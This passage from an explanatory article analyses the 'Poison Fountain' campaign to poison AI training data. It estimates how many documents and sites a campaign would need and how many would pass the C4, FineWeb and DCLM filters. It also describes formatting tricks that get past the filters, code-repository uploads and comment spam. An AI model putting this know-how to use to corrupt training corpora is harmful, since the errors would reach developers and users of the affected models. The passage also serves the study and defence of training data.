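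The table assumes a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The median piece of code from Poison Fountain is 130 lines long, or about 1,300 tokens at ten tokens per line, and the table assumes that the project's text documents are the same length. The last three columns use the rates at which the project's text passed the published filters of three web datasets.

| Poison rate | Tokens needed | Documents needed in the corpus | Documents to crawl, C4 filters (50.8% pass) | FineWeb filters (13.0% pass) | DCLM filters (0.1% pass) |
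|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 150 million | 115,000 | 230,000 | 890,000 | 115 million |
| 0.1% | 15 billion | 11.5 million | 23 million | 89 million | 11.5 billion |
| 1% | 150 billion | 115 million | 230 million | 890 million | 115 billion |

The DCLM column is very uncertain, because only about one of the 968 text documents passed those filters.

The 14 documents in Common Crawl total about 18,000 tokens. Even if all of them passed every filter, a poisoning rate of 0.001% would require about 8,000 times as many tokens.

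A campaign with more sites could supply far more pages. Nepenthes is a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, and Common Crawl stored 495 distinct pages from its public maze in the same six months. If each site contributed 500 pages and FineWeb's filters were applied, a campaign would need about 1,800 sites for a poisoning rate of 0.001%, 180,000 for 0.1% and 1.8 million for 1%. Running the sites for longer, or getting crawlers to take more pages from each, would reduce the number of sites needed.

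Crawler traffic would not limit a poisoning campaign. AI crawlers made more than 50 billion requests a day to the network of Cloudflare, an internet services company, according to figures reproduced in *AI Data Poisoning* (Schneier, 2025). The 89 million documents in the table equal less than 0.2% of one day's requests. Many website owners are also unhappy, since more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025, but blocking a crawler is a much smaller step than feeding it false information.

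#### Uploading code instead

Developers also collect code from public repositories, and their filters for code are easier to pass. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the filters of StarCoder2, a model trained on such code. It passed 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary files from GitHub. A tool named Slopinator already packages poisoned code into repositories and uploads them.

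Code collections are also smaller than web collections. In a collection of one trillion tokens, reaching a poison rate of 0.1% would take about 820,000 uploaded files after filtering. The 93.6% rate applies only to uploaded files. Code that a crawler finds on a web page would face the filters for web text, and the researchers did not report how much of it would pass.

### Why filters and deduplication are unreliable barriers

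Deduplication removes copies and near-copies of a document. It barely affects Poison Fountain, because 98.0% of the collected responses were unique. Of 525 archived pages from Poison Fountain and Nepenthes, only 16 were duplicates. But a blogger's homemade trap reused a small pool of pages, and its 179 captures contained only 55 distinct documents.

Filters remove more of the text, but 97.2% of the removals come from one rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter. The rule does not check whether the text is true, and technical documentation is full of numbers and symbols. FineWeb's filters kept only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation, an even smaller share than they kept of the poison. Of the 27 audited text documents that passed the filters, 23 were faulty.

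A campaigner could therefore get more poison through by changing its format. In a test with a rebuilt version of the blogger's trap, 91.9% of the nonsense pages passed FineWeb's filters when paragraphs ended in punctuation, compared with 16.4% when they did not. Anyone can run these filters on their pages before publishing them, though AI companies may use others that are not public.

Filtering can also raise the poison rate if it removes a larger share of clean pages than of poisoned ones. FineWeb's filters kept 13.0% of the Poison Fountain text but only 8.7% of a raw sample from Common Crawl, mostly because many pages in the sample were not in English. If 0.010% of the crawled documents were poison, the share after filtering would be about 0.015%. The filters kept 33.2% of the sample's English pages, however, so filtering would lower the poison's share of English text.

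These rates come from simulated filtering, but one real dataset supports them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched two of the crawls behind FineWeb, which contain 443 million documents, and found one Nepenthes page. Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in those two crawls, and FineWeb's filters pass about 3% of such pages, so the researchers would expect to find one. The released dataset ends in June 2025, before Poison Fountain began.

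#### Comments on other people's websites

A campaigner without a website could post comments on other people's sites. Graf and colleagues estimated what share of such comments would reach a training set, without posting any on live sites. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. Software that extracts a page's main text kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted into copies of such pages, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of 0.13%, which deduplication did not change.

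At that rate, placing 250 documents would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which automated software could manage. General damage would take far more attempts. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so poisoning 0.001% of 15 trillion tokens would require three million surviving comments and attempts on more than two billion pages.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural poison but preserved about two thirds of the false claims. Poison Fountain's invented facts might also survive rewriting.

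### No measured effect on a trained model

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train a model on Poison Fountain's output, and no published experiment appears to have done so. No AI laboratory appears to have responded publicly to the campaign either. Its effect on models is therefore unknown.

The nearest evidence concerns ordinary bugs. *Model See, Model Do* (2026) compared how often code models reproduced a buggy piece of code and its corrected version, depending on which of the two had been in their training data. The models produced the bug more often in every case. This preference was strongest when they had seen only the bug, but it held even when they had seen only the correction, so exposure in training cannot be the whole explanation. Larger models did no better.

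*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, 2026) reviewed 114 papers and found 12 recurring links between faults in training data and faults in generated code. One of the field's open needs it lists is controlled attribution, which would establish that particular data caused a particular fault.

In a simple controlled test of Poison Fountain, researchers would train one model with the poisoned documents and another with corrected versions, then compare the programs each wrote. The corrected versions matter because a poisoned document may still be mostly correct. If five lines in a 130-line program are wrong, the model still learns ordinary code from the other 125, so a poison rate counted in whole documents overstates the amount of bad material. Repeating the test at several model sizes would show whether a larger model kept its advantage.

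### The case for poisoning and the doubts

According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, Poison Fountain's organisers argue that regulation cannot stop a technology already available worldwide, so sabotage is a necessary "weapon". Others defend data poisoning as protest. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026) places it in a tradition of civil disobedience and workplace sabotage that includes Rosa Parks' refusal to give up her bus seat and hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls.

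The campaign could also create work for developers without damaging any model, since they may have to check documents for truth as well as style. Such checks are difficult to automate. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues asked six language models to identify faulty documents, and the best two agreed with human annotators on 80% of the documents. Labelling every document faulty would have matched the annotators on 68%. Stronger models might do better, and developers can test code by running it. They can also block the feed's own address, but the ordinary websites that relay the feed are harder to block.

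TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says the campaigns are unlikely to hurt their intended targets, because large companies filter their data. It warns of more harm to specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often have narrower datasets and fewer security checks. The dose calculation supports part of this concern, since poisoning 0.1% of a specialised dataset of 10 billion tokens takes only about 7,700 documents of the length assumed above. Those documents would, however, have to be on a subject that the developer was collecting.

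False pages can also mislead human readers and search tools. Cloudflare's trap for unwanted crawlers wastes their time without adding deliberate errors to the web, because it serves them real scientific facts unrelated to the website.
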